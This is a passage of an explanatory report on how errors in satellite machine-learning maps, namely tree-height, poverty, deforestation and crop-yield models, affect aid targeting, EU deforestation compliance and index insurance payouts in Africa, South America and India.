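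A linear classifier on AlphaEarth embeddings had the largest drop, from 21.93 to 13.79 at 100 pixels per class. Balanced sampling largely avoided the loss, and the classifier scored 22.21. A developer with a large foreign dataset should therefore limit how much of it is used for training, or give local examples more weight.

Pretraining matters a great deal with so few labels. With ten labeled pixels per class, two networks trained from scratch scored 5.84 and 9.71, both lower than the all-background map. A simple classifier trained on fixed OlmoEarth embeddings scored 21.80, almost as high as full fine-tuning, with much less computing. A ministry could train such a classifier itself with an ordinary computer and published embeddings.

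Collecting the 800 pixels would be harder than it sounds. Wolters and colleagues drew them from an existing farm register, which leaves out many small farms but shows where the declared pineapple fields are. A team visiting random fields would find mostly common crops, as in the Kenyan helmet dataset, which is mostly maize. Several pixels from one field also provide less information than the same number from different fields.

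These scores are not directly comparable with the best model's 25.28 on unseen islands, because the two tests average their scores differently. The experiments also don't test combining plentiful labels from neighbouring islands with a few from the island being mapped, which many map-makers would want to do.

### A local model against four global maps

If a region has enough labels of its own, a small model trained only on them can beat much larger global models. Rolf, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Contrasting local and global modeling with machine learning and satellite data*, for estimating tree height in Karingani Game Reserve, a savanna of about 1,450 square kilometres in Mozambique. Their labels came from drone laser scans of 24 sites in 2021. They trained on 12 sites, used six to choose the settings and tested on the remaining six, then repeated this with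 three other divisions of the sites.

| Model or map | Local labels | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Yes | 1.64 m | 0.57 |
| Larger network, no pretraining | Yes | 1.94 m | 0.40 |
| Larger network, pretrained on global tree heights | Yes | 1.98 m | 0.37 |
| Best of four global maps | No | 2.43 m | 0.05 |
| Worst of four global maps | No | 4.51 m | −2.26 |

A map showing the same average height everywhere would have an error of about 2.5 metres, and three of the four global maps did worse. The three maps with published global figures had smaller errors in Karingani than worldwide, so the site is not unusually difficult for them. A map from 2021 was more accurate than two later ones, perhaps because it used a separate model fitted to each part of the world.

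The pretrained network did no better than the same network without pretraining. The amount of labelled data explains much of the difference from the French results. Twelve drone sites supply about 2.5 million labelled pixels, compared with 80 in the smallest French experiment. Rolf and colleagues also retrained only the last few layers of the larger network, so full retraining might have made better use of what it had learned elsewhere.

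With three training sites instead of 12, the small network's error rose by 0.25 metres to about 1.9 metres, still lower than that of any global map. But the researchers had chosen the network's settings using the larger training set and six additional sites, so a team with only three sites would probably do somewhat worse.

Some of the global maps' error is calibration error, which is easier to correct. Rolf and colleagues estimated each site's biomass from the drone data and fitted a straight line relating each map's tree heights to those estimates. With this fit, a global map from Meta with 1-metre pixels explained 52% of the variation in biomass between sites, the same as the local model, even though its heights were off by 3.5 metres. A user who wants to know which parts of a reserve hold more carbon may need only enough local measurements to fit that line, but would need the local model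 to find the height of trees at each point.

Rolf and colleagues expect the local model to do terribly outside the area it was trained for, and all their test sites were in the same reserve. Adding coordinates helped Crasto and Rolf's worldwide land-use model, but in Karingani it made little difference and may have made the predictions slightly worse. Coordinates help a model make predictions for places that lie between its training locations, but they can cause errors outside the range of the training data.

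### What the methods cost and who would pay

| Method | Main requirement | Main cost | Likely payer | Gain in regions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Some labels from every region | Retraining | Developer | None to be expected |
| Location encoder | Coordinates for every image | About a million extra parameters | Developer | Shown for wealth in held-out African countries |
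| Test-time training | Matching data layers for every tile | Computing for each prediction | Map-maker | 1% to 9% of the distance to a perfect score |
| A few local labels | Tens or hundreds of labels per class | Field visits | Ministry, donor or aid agency | Needs labels from the region |
| Local model | Dense local labels | Drone flights or large surveys | Land manager or donor | Needs labels from the region |

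A location encoder adds only about 1 million trainable parameters, so it is practical to try on any model. The total rose from 428 million to 429 million on the land-use task and from 11.2 million to 12.3 million on the wealth task. One drawback of group DRO is that users in well-covered regions may get a slightly less accurate map in return for a more accurate one in the worst-performing region.

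Test-time training makes each map slower to produce. It took 0.4 to 0.9 seconds per tile on a high-end graphics processor, roughly 80 to 180 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Kenya covers about 350,000 tiles of that size, so at 0.7 seconds each, mapping the whole country would take nearly three days on one processor instead of about an hour. That is manageable for a national map, but a small gain may not justify preparing 12 data layers for every tile.

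Local labels take the most work because each new place needs its own. In Karingani, each drone site took about a day, including travel, so the 18 sites used for training and choosing settings took about 18 days. Mozambique is roughly 550 times as large as the reserve, so surveying it at the same density would take about 10,000 drone-days. Neighbouring areas could share labels to reduce that total, but even 1,000 drone-days would be a large programme. Crop labels also go out of date, and any of these projects needs a separate set of labels for testing.

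A developer can spread the cost of improving a training method over users everywhere, but labels from one district mainly benefit that district. Commercial developers therefore have little reason to pay for labels in places with few customers, so governments and donors have to pay for them.

Choosing carefully where to collect labels can make a labelling budget more effective. *Mapping on a Budget* (Carleton and Rolf, 2025) treats this choice as an optimisation problem with a fixed total budget and survey costs that vary by place. In simulations of four mapping tasks across three continents, choosing samples this way brought substantial gains.

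Where new labels are collected depends on what the planner wants to maximise. Suppose a label costs $20 near a main road and $100 in a remote district. A budget of $10,000 buys 500 labels near roads, 100 in the remote district, or a mix such as 250 near roads and 50 in the district. If the goal is average accuracy and most farmland lies near roads, the best plan may leave out the remote district again. A ministry that wants a usable map there has to make worst-region accuracy the goal or reserve part of the budget for that district.

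## Satellite poverty maps and the people aid misses

A poverty map estimates the wealth of every village or neighbourhood in a country, including those that no survey team has visited. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that governments have used satellite-based maps to direct social assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. If the map overestimates a poor village's wealth, the village may miss out on aid it qualifies for, which is called an exclusion error.

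It takes four steps to make a map and allocate aid with it:

1. Survey household wealth in some villages. Many incomes are informal and irregular, so surveyors often record possessions instead. The International Wealth Index runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them, including a car, a television and a flush toilet.
2. Train a model to predict each surveyed village's average wealth from satellite images.
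3. Use the model to predict wealth everywhere else.
4. Rank all places and fund the ones that look poorest until the budget runs out.

Some errors start in the training data. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the main source for Africa, shift each published location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in the countryside to protect privacy, so a model may learn from images of the wrong village. In *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, Pettersson and Daoud (2025) adjusted their training for these shifts and linked each place to others nearby, but the links improved accuracy only slightly.

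Possessions are also an imperfect measure of poverty. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared an asset index with official estimates of how many people in Sri Lanka consume too little. The 25 poorest divisions by assets included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption.

### Urban and rural errors in ten countries

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tested satellite poverty maps in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They trained a simple model on three-quarters of the surveyed places in each country and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table gives the range of country averages.

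| Measure | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest 20% of places found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

Random selection would miss 80% of the poorest places. The maps are useful because they miss fewer, but they still miss 29% to 46% nationwide. The simulated programme funds a fixed number of places, so for each of the poorest places it misses, a less poor one gets the money.

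Much of the wealth models' accuracy at the national level comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock found that image embeddings made without any wealth data were much more alike for two rural places than for a rural and an urban place. Outside India and the United States, a model that predicted only whether a place was urban had a rank correlation 0.07 to 0.26 below the wealth model's. A gap of 0.26 is substantial, so in some countries the images do contain other information about wealth. Crasto and Rolf found on the WILDS wealth test that adding each image's location can also improve predictions within the urban or rural group.

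The maps also changed how much aid went to rural areas. In eight countries, rural places received 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have with the survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, they received 2 to 3 points more. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock attribute this to two opposing errors. The model's predictions for poor rural places are too close to the national average, so these places receive less aid. But the model also predicts more wealth where there are buildings and roads, so it can miss poor people in cities. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth and urbanisation are less closely linked, the second error was larger.

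These results are probably better than a country without a survey could expect, because the test places were chosen by random splits. In Sri Lanka, the share of poor places found was 4.1 percentage points higher with random splits than with whole divisions held out.

*Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) found that in East Africa, models applied to unsurveyed areas overestimate welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They underestimate it in richer, more urban and more diversified places. Models that account for location improved overall accuracy but helped little in the areas with the largest errors.

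Combining satellite data with phone records can help more. Algama and colleagues used both to map 13,985 small areas of Sri Lanka and found 83% of the poorest quarter by assets, compared with 45% for a ranking by night-time lights. Among larger divisions, the combined model found 86% of the 25 poorest, compared with 69% for satellite and other geographic data alone. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers could not rule out that the model's image-processing component had been exposed to the test labels. The figures also measure agreement with the asset index, and if the model's misses are unrelated to consumption, it would find only about 15 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption.

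Prediction errors were 10.8% higher in places whose wealth differed from their neighbours'. A poor village surrounded by richer ones is therefore at particular risk of being overlooked.

### Why the poorest places look less poor

Suppose ten villages look the same in satellite images, but their wealth ranges from 10 to 40 on the index, with an average of 25. A model that minimises squared error will predict 25 for all ten. This shrinkage towards the mean makes the poorest village look 15 points richer than it is and the richest 15 points poorer.

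Let y be a place's true difference from the average and ŷ the difference on the map. A simple description of shrinkage is

ŷ = k × y + random error

where k is the share of the true difference that the map keeps. If the predictions are right on average at every predicted level, k equals the model's R², so a model that explains less of the variation in wealth shrinks its predictions more. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, found an average k of 0.79 for African models with an R² of about 0.75.

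Shrinkage changes which places get aid if k differs between regions. The example below gives wealth in standard deviations from the national average and sets random error to zero.

| Village | True wealth | Share kept | Wealth on the map | Wealth on the map if both keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 80% | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| B | −1.6 | 40% | −0.64 | −1.28 |

Village B is poorer, but A looks poorer on the map. If the budget covers only one of them, A gets the money. With equal shrinkage, B would still rank as poorer than A, and a programme that funds a fixed number of the poorest places would choose correctly.

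Equal shrinkage still causes errors if eligibility depends on a fixed poverty line. If the line is −1.0 and the model shrinks every score to 80% of its true value, a village at −1.2 appears at −0.96 and gets no aid. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, measured errors of this kind for about 70,000 African neighbourhoods, using a poverty line of 20 on the wealth index. Their model had an R² of 0.75, but of the neighbourhoods that were below the line, it placed 20% above it. Random error also contributes to this figure.

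Shrinkage can also make an aid programme look less effective than it is. If k is 0.79, a programme that raises wealth by 10 points will appear to raise it by only 7.9.

### Corrections and the surveys they need

The simplest correction is linear calibration. Researchers compare predictions with survey results not used in training, estimate k, and divide each predicted difference by it. In the example, −0.80 / 0.8 gives −1.0 for village A and −0.64 / 0.4 gives −1.6 for village B, which restores the correct order.

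This correction works only because the two villages have separate values of k. Dividing every prediction by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged. Correcting the order in which villages receive aid therefore requires survey data from each region where shrinkage differs, and regions with poor maps often lack such data. Dividing by k also magnifies random error, by a factor of 2.5 when k is 0.4.

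| Correction | Data needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear calibration | Surveys kept out of training, from each region if k varies | Restores the scale of the differences |
| Tweedie's correction | The same | Raised k for district averages from 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Changed training loss | The original training surveys | Raised k from 0.79 to 0.99 but lowered R² to about 0.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | New surveys in the area under study | Corrects an area's average |
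| Urban-rural recalibration | Training surveys and a reliable urban or rural label for every place | Corrects the split of aid between the two groups |

Tweedie's correction shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on the model's random error and on how common similar predictions are. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud found that the correction reduced the average error for districts from 2.67 to 2.39 points on the wealth index.

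*Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021), a study of access to electricity, adds a penalty to the loss based on the fifth of the wealth distribution where the average prediction is furthest from the truth. This discourages the model from overestimating the wealth of the poorest fifth, but it requires retraining the model.

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average error in newly surveyed places from the average prediction elsewhere. If a map gives a district an average wealth of 30 and overestimates the surveyed villages by 4 points, the corrected average is 26. The correction does not change the ranking of villages within the district. The method needs many new surveys to work well. When Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud used it to estimate the effects of aid projects with 10% fresh data, its average error was 0.73, slightly worse than the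 0.69 without correction. Tweedie's correction had an error of 0.57, although prediction-powered inference did better with more fresh data.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tried two forms of urban-rural recalibration. The first shifts the predictions so that the urban and rural averages match the survey. This often brought the urban-rural split of aid closer to the correct one, but it can make matters worse where the main problem is overlooked urban poverty. The second gives urban and rural areas separate quotas, which brought the split close to correct in every country. Neither generally helped when the urban and rural labels came from satellite images. Even with a correct quota, aid may not reach the right villages within each group.

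### Exclusion errors in Togo's Novissi programme

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. The programme first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, identified by their occupations on the voter roll.

Later that year, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the programme to the rural poor. They used a satellite wealth map to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, a second model estimated each phone subscriber's poverty from records of calls, texts and other phone use. The budget could cover 29% of the people there.

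Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared this method with other rules in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each rule would miss, both in the 100 cantons and in a hypothetical national programme.

| Rule | 100 cantons | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
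| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test, not available in Togo | no data | 37% |

The phone method missed fewer poor people in the 100 cantons than any other rule Togo could have used. Nationally, paying all agricultural workers, the poorest occupation group, would have done slightly better. A proxy means test, which estimates consumption from household characteristics, would have done much better, but it needs a household register that Togo did not have. The test's 37% figure is optimistic, because such tests become less accurate as they age.

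The 53% measures only the second step, the choice of people within the 100 cantons. It does not count poor people in the other 297 cantons, whom the satellite map had already excluded. The comparison also somewhat favours the phone method, because Aiken, Bellue and colleagues trained the phone model to predict the same estimate they used to define poverty. They had no consumption data for the rural programme, and the estimate captured about 48% of the variation in consumption.

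Many people dropped out before the model assessed them. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. The model then correctly identified 47% of the poor. If these three steps were independent, about 14% of the eligible poor would have received money. Phone ownership was another barrier, especially for rural women, 33% of whom had a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that check covers only people with usable phone records.

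The model also needs regular updates. When either the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic targeting.

### When no recent survey exists

The case for an imperfect map is strongest in an emergency like Togo's, where the alternative is a cruder rule or no targeted aid. Only half of the poorest countries have completed a census in the past ten years, according to Aiken, Bellue and colleagues. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud think new rounds of the DHS are unlikely after cuts to the United States Agency for International Development, which funded the surveys.

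Old surveys can be poor guides to current wealth. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) compared local wealth in censuses ten years apart. The earlier census predicted the later one with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. A general change in wealth could explain part of the Mozambican result, and such a change need not alter which villages are poorest.

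Zheng and colleagues' own model, Tempov, can update such data with few new survey results. After training on Malawi's 2008 census, it needed only 144 places from a 2016 survey, a tenth of the total, to match what other foundation models achieved with the full survey. For Africa as a whole, its R² was 0.63. In countries left out of training, it predicted how places ranked by wealth better than it predicted their wealth levels. A government with no survey could therefore use it more safely to rank districts than to decide who falls below a fixed poverty line.

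The argument for a satellite-only map is much weaker where better data exist. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia found that maps based on public geographic data performed poorly against true poverty rates and were no better at targeting than traditional maps, which require more data. In *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, Pritadrajati (2026) adds that accuracy scores don't fully account for households missing from the data or for how people respond to eligibility rules.

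A government can also use the map to decide where to send surveyors. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues propose a procedure called SAFE, in which the government withholds aid from places that are very likely above the poverty line, funds those that are clearly below it, and surveys the uncertain ones before deciding. The government sets the largest share of eligible places it is willing to miss, and SAFE uses a small survey to set the cut-offs accordingly.

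In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible place than surveying everywhere or dividing the money equally. The researchers set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would leave nothing for aid. Cheaper surveys would narrow SAFE's advantage.

The limit on missed places holds only if the calibration survey resembles the places receiving aid, so Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region. The limit is also an average, as in other uses of conformal prediction, so SAFE could miss a much larger share of eligible places in one region and still meet the limit nationally.

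## Who pays when forest maps and crop insurance models are wrong

Errors in poverty maps can send aid to the wrong village, while errors in forest maps and crop models affect farmers through trade and insurance. A coffee grower may lose a buyer because a map wrongly shows the farm as forest, and a government or farmer with drought insurance may receive no payout after a failed harvest because the model was wrong.

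### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The European Union adopted its Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) in 2023. It requires importers of seven commodities, including coffee and cocoa, to show that nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce them.

The EU has twice postponed the start of its deforestation rules. They are now due to apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and to some firms already covered by EU timber rules, while most micro and small enterprises have until 30 June 2027 (Mercer, 2026, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*). The later date may not help a small grower outside Europe, because a large EU buyer can ask for the grower's records as soon as the buyer's own duties begin.

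The importer first collects the coordinates of the plots, compares them with maps and other evidence, and judges whether the risk of deforestation is low enough to buy. National authorities in the EU then check some importers and can fine them. A grower can offer photographs or planting records, but the importer decides whether these are enough. Importers have a reason to avoid any plot that a map marks as doubtful, because they risk a fine if they wrongly accept it and can often buy from someone else if they wrongly reject it.

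### Why shaded coffee looks like forest

The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees over 5 metres tall and canopy cover of more than 10%, excluding land used mainly for farming. Coffee and cocoa often grow beneath taller shade trees, and satellites record mostly the top of the canopy. A shaded coffee farm can therefore meet the height and canopy thresholds and differ from forest only in how people use the land. This resembles concept shift, since identical images from different places can require different labels.

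Oil palms are easier to recognise than smallholder coffee and cocoa because companies plant them in large, evenly spaced rows. The smallholder crops have irregular canopies, and many plots cover only a fraction of a hectare, so pixels that mix the crop with surrounding land make them even harder to identify.

Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*. The team, led from Google DeepMind, trained a model on optical and radar images to map tree crops in 2020 at 10-metre resolution. They then compared their map with the global forest map from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Importers can use the Centre's map as a reference for where forest stood at the cut-off date.

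The team's model mapped 8.7 million hectares of tree crops. The first version of the EU map labelled 5.50 million of those hectares as forest, and the second version reduced this to 3.27 million, or 37%. The area of disagreement fell by 53% in Brazil and 50% in Chile but only 12% in Colombia, where the second version generally labels large oil palm plantations correctly but still often labels small coffee plots as forest.

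The 3.27 million hectares probably overstate the EU map's error, because the tree-crop map has errors too. About 18% of the points it marked as tree crops were something else, and some of those may be real forest. On reference points that people labelled from very high-resolution images, the second version of the EU map had an error rate of 10%, down from 43% for the first. Ten per cent of 8.7 million hectares would be about 0.9 million.

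The team's own map had an error rate of only 4% on these points, but this makes it look more accurate than it is, because 40% of the points came from land it had already marked as tree crops. In countries with enough tree crops for a reliable estimate, the map found only 66% of them, weighted by area. Recall on the model's held-out test set had been 87%, so the probability sample again gave a worse result.

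### From a map error to a lost sale

A farm labeled as forest looks newly deforested only if there is also a sign of clearing after 2020. Ordinary farm work can produce that sign. When a grower cuts down old trees to replant, a satellite may record the opening in the canopy as forest loss.

Such confusion was common in the past. Jiang and colleagues found that 23% of the mapped tree-crop area overlapped with recorded forest loss between 2000 and 2020. When they checked a sample of the overlap in older high-resolution images, tree crops had replaced forest in 36% of cases, but in 35% the recorded loss was replanting or other work on existing plantations, typically those of smallholders.

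The EU map informs risk checks but is not legally binding. Jiang and colleagues accept that compliance depends on plot locations and proper investigation, not on maps alone. But the map can still influence purchases. An importer that sees a plot labeled as forest has to ask for more evidence or find another supplier, and either choice can cost the grower money.

Jiang and colleagues document the map error and warn that it could burden smallholders, who already face high compliance costs, but they do not document a grower who lost a buyer because of it. In early December 2026, the regulation did not yet apply, so EU authorities could not have refused a shipment under it, although buyers may already have begun to change suppliers in preparation. SCS Global Services' *EUDR 2026* (2026), a certification company's guide to the Commission's May review, says that compliance costs have fallen by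 75%, but even if that is right, lower costs do not correct an error in a plot's forest label.

Local evidence could correct some errors before they reach a buyer. Jiang and colleagues plan to release each pixel's probability of being a tree crop so that users can set a threshold suited to their region. They also want more field data from shaded farms, which are still hard to map with their method.

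### Index insurance and basis risk

Conventional crop insurance requires someone to assess the damage on each farm, which can cost more than a smallholder's policy is worth. Index insurance pays according to a measure such as rainfall or a village's average yield. It is cheaper to run, and policyholders can't increase their payout by neglecting their crops.

The disadvantage of index insurance is basis risk, the chance that the index does not match the policyholder's loss. Suppose a policy pays when the average yield in a village falls by more than 20%. A farmer who loses 60% of a crop to hail gets nothing if the village average falls by only 10%. A better yield model would not help this farmer, because the index was accurate for the village. But if the village average had actually fallen by 30% and the model estimated 10%, a better model would have triggered a payout.

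The first problem had already occurred at national scale in Malawi. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes four years of drought contracts based on a national average. They never paid out, because whenever one part of the country had a drought, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

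In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The premium was $4.7 million and the maximum payout $30 million. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, determines a payout in four steps:

1. Estimate rainfall from satellite data.
2. Compare it with the water that a chosen reference crop needs during its growing period.
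3. Use fixed information about the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the shortfall affects.
4. Convert that number into a response cost and compare the cost with the threshold in the policy.

This crop model is rule-based. People choose its settings, including the crop, and it does not learn to recognise droughts from labelled examples. The Malawian case is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of machine learning, but it does show what happens when a model assumes a cropping system that farmers no longer use.

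Malawi's policy would pay if ARC's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a response cost above $58.58 million. The president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May a national committee working with United Nations agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, so the policy paid nothing. It placed them in two central districts, while field studies had found the south to be worst hit.

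The satellite rainfall data agreed with rain gauges, according to African Risk Capacity (2016), so the insurer looked elsewhere for the cause. Household surveys done with Malawian researchers showed that it was the model's reference crop. The model assumed maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, but many farmers had switched to varieties that mature in 90. According to Reeves, the researchers estimated that 60% of the maize was short-season.

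A dry month takes up a third of a 90-day crop's life but less than a quarter of a 130-day crop's, and the shorter-season crop has less time to recover when rain returns. Correcting the maize variety in the model raised its estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million, enough to trigger a payout of about $8.1 million.

The corrected payout may still have been too low. The policy's thresholds imply a response cost of about $42 per person, so a response for two million people would cost $84 million, about $26 million above the threshold. The $8.1 million payout was roughly a third of that excess. If the amended policy otherwise kept the same terms, a count of 6.5 million people would have triggered the maximum payout of $30 million. This comparison is rough because the model's count of affected people is not designed to equal the number who need food aid.

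Malawi's government and ARC had chosen the model's settings together, so they shared responsibility for the wrong reference crop. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision. Newspapers and campaigners pressed the government, which took the matter up with ARC. A senior official told Reeves that ARC had refused a review and that the government had to appeal to ARC's board. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. The villagers Reeves interviewed knew nothing about the policy.

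Malawi's government had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. ARC announced the payout in November and paid it in January 2017. In the eight months after May, the government had to find other money, and hungry households had to wait for whatever it could raise. The payout covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million response, and the premium had been more than half the size of the payout. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season.

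ARC and ActionAid disagree about what went wrong. ARC calls the model robust and blames an incorrect input. Reeves argues that the model also leaves out rising food prices, earlier droughts and the crop's stage of growth when a dry spell occurs. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance more generally, and VOA reported that ARC rejected its findings. climatechange.ie's *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds* quotes an insurer's spokesperson as saying the money had helped fund cash transfers and refill grain reserves.

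GFDRR, a disaster-risk facility managed by the World Bank, also tested how much changes in the inputs alter the model's results (GFDRR 2017). Maize in Malawi was one of its cases, and it describes its findings as preliminary. Such a test before the policy was sold could have shown how much depended on the choice of maize.

### Satellite yields in India

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), is far larger. The Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office, counts more than 920 million insured applications in ten years and claims worth over Rs 2.06 trillion. For most losses, the scheme is index insurance, and the index is the average yield of a village or group of villages.

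Officials traditionally estimate this yield with crop-cutting experiments, in which they harvest and weigh the crop from small plots in randomly chosen fields. In 2023 the government introduced YES-TECH, a system that estimates yields from satellite images, weather data and models. Nationally, these estimates must have a weight of at least 30%, and crop cutting supplies the rest. YES-TECH first covered rice and wheat. The government added soybean from the 2024 monsoon season (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

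Madhya Pradesh gives the satellite estimates a weight of 100%. Mahaur and Khurana examined the results in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (2026), a study for the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and advocacy organisation in Delhi. They interviewed about 50 farmers from 13 villages in three districts, along with officials and insurers.

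A state science council produces the yield estimates, and a national remote-sensing centre and a committee review them. Insurers run their own models, and the committee may consider their results if the estimates conflict. Farmers have no comparable role. They used to question the patwari, the village land-records official, but many told Mahaur and Khurana that they no longer knew whom to approach. District officials said they also lacked details of the yield assessment and could not answer complaints properly.

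For monsoon crops such as soybean, the state uses a machine-learning model trained partly on past crop-cutting results. For winter wheat, it uses a semi-physical model, which estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbs and converts into plant matter.

### How a yield error changes the claim

The scheme calculates a claim as follows:

claim = (threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield × sum insured

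The threshold is the average yield of the best five of the past seven years, multiplied by a coverage level such as 90%. The "actual yield" is an estimate. In Mahaur and Khurana's example, a threshold of 999 kilograms per hectare, an actual yield of 750 and a sum insured of Rs 42,000 per hectare give a claim of Rs 10,468.

Insurance staff said that the satellite estimates could still be wrong by 20–30%. The table shows the example with errors of that size, on the assumption that crop cutting gives the correct yield.

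| Error in satellite yield | Claim with 100% satellite weight | Claim with 30% satellite weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% too low | Rs 19,928 | Rs 13,306 |
| 20% too low | Rs 16,775 | Rs 12,360 |
| None | Rs 10,468 | Rs 10,468 |
| 20% too high | Rs 4,162 | Rs 8,577 |
| 30% too high | Rs 1,009 | Rs 7,631 |

A satellite yield estimate that is 20% too high cuts the claim by 60% when the state relies on satellites alone, but by only 18% when satellite estimates get 30% of the weight. The advantage of the mixed system depends on honest crop cutting, which Madhya Pradesh may not have had.

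Soybean farmers with large holdings complained to Mahaur and Khurana that payouts had fallen. Some described crops that looked healthy but had empty pods, and a local agriculture officer confirmed several such cases near Bhopal. A model that relies on leaf greenness could easily overestimate these yields. Farmers also doubted that satellites would detect animal damage.

Some small farmers, by contrast, said that influential neighbours had previously persuaded officials to report low yields and had collected large payouts, while small farmers got little. District officials and insurers also described manipulation. State officials said that rice farmers in Jabalpur began to receive payouts under the new system after several years without any.

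Insurers argue that past manipulation explains today's low payouts. Reporting low yields brought large claims at the time but also lowered the threshold for later years. In a second example, Mahaur and Khurana lower the past yields, which reduces the threshold by 24%, from 999 to 762 kilograms. With the actual yield still at 750 kilograms, the claim falls by 94%, from Rs 10,468 to Rs 677.

Mahaur and Khurana accept this as the main cause, but the machine-learning model was trained on the same manipulated yields, so it may underestimate current yields too. If the threshold and the actual yield were both 24% too low, the errors would cancel out in the formula and the claim would stay the same. The insurers' explanation therefore works only if the new estimates are less biased than the old records.

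Shrinkage towards the mean, which makes poor villages look richer on wealth maps, could also reduce payouts. If a normal yield is 1,000 kilograms and drought cuts it to 700, a model that captures only 60% of the drop will estimate 820. Nobody has shown that this happened in Madhya Pradesh, but comparing the model with carefully supervised crop cutting in bad years would show whether it did. Flawed records used to set the threshold should matter less over time, since the formula uses only the past seven years.

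### Disputes and official replies

One of the largest alleged losses came before YES-TECH. Lok Sabha's *Regarding crop insurance claims under Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* records Rahul Kaswan, the member of parliament for Churu in Rajasthan, telling the lower house that farmers there had received about Rs 2 billion for the 2021 monsoon season and that crop cutting entitled them to Rs 5 billion. A farmer quoted in NewsClick's *Churu Farmers Deprived of Claims Under PM Fasal Bima Yojana* blamed the state for switching arbitrarily from crop cutting to satellite images. The Rs 3 billion difference is based on Kaswan's figures and reflects a disagreement between two methods, either of which could be wrong.

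In February 2025 the government told parliament that every participating state had settled its 2023 monsoon claims using YES-TECH and that "no dispute has been reported from any of the stakeholders" (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *Assessment of Crop Losses Through Satellite*, 2025). Disputes were public by November, when agriculture minister Shivraj Singh Chouhan called an urgent meeting after reports of payments as low as Rs 1 or Rs 5, which he described as a "mockery of farmers", according to Indian Cooperative.

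Officials told Chouhan that some tiny payments were first instalments to farmers with several applications and would rise after surveys. He rejected that explanation, ordered field checks of the smallest payouts and asked for a review of remote sensing's accuracy, KNN India reported. The episode does not show that satellite errors caused the tiny payments.

Payout totals don't settle the question either. The magazine article *Beyond the lens* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) reports that monsoon-season claims in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha fell by 75% between 2018 and 2024, from Rs 2.18 billion to Rs 552 million. Winter claims fell by 92%. But state officials say recent seasons brought fewer losses, and earlier manipulation may have inflated the 2018 figure.

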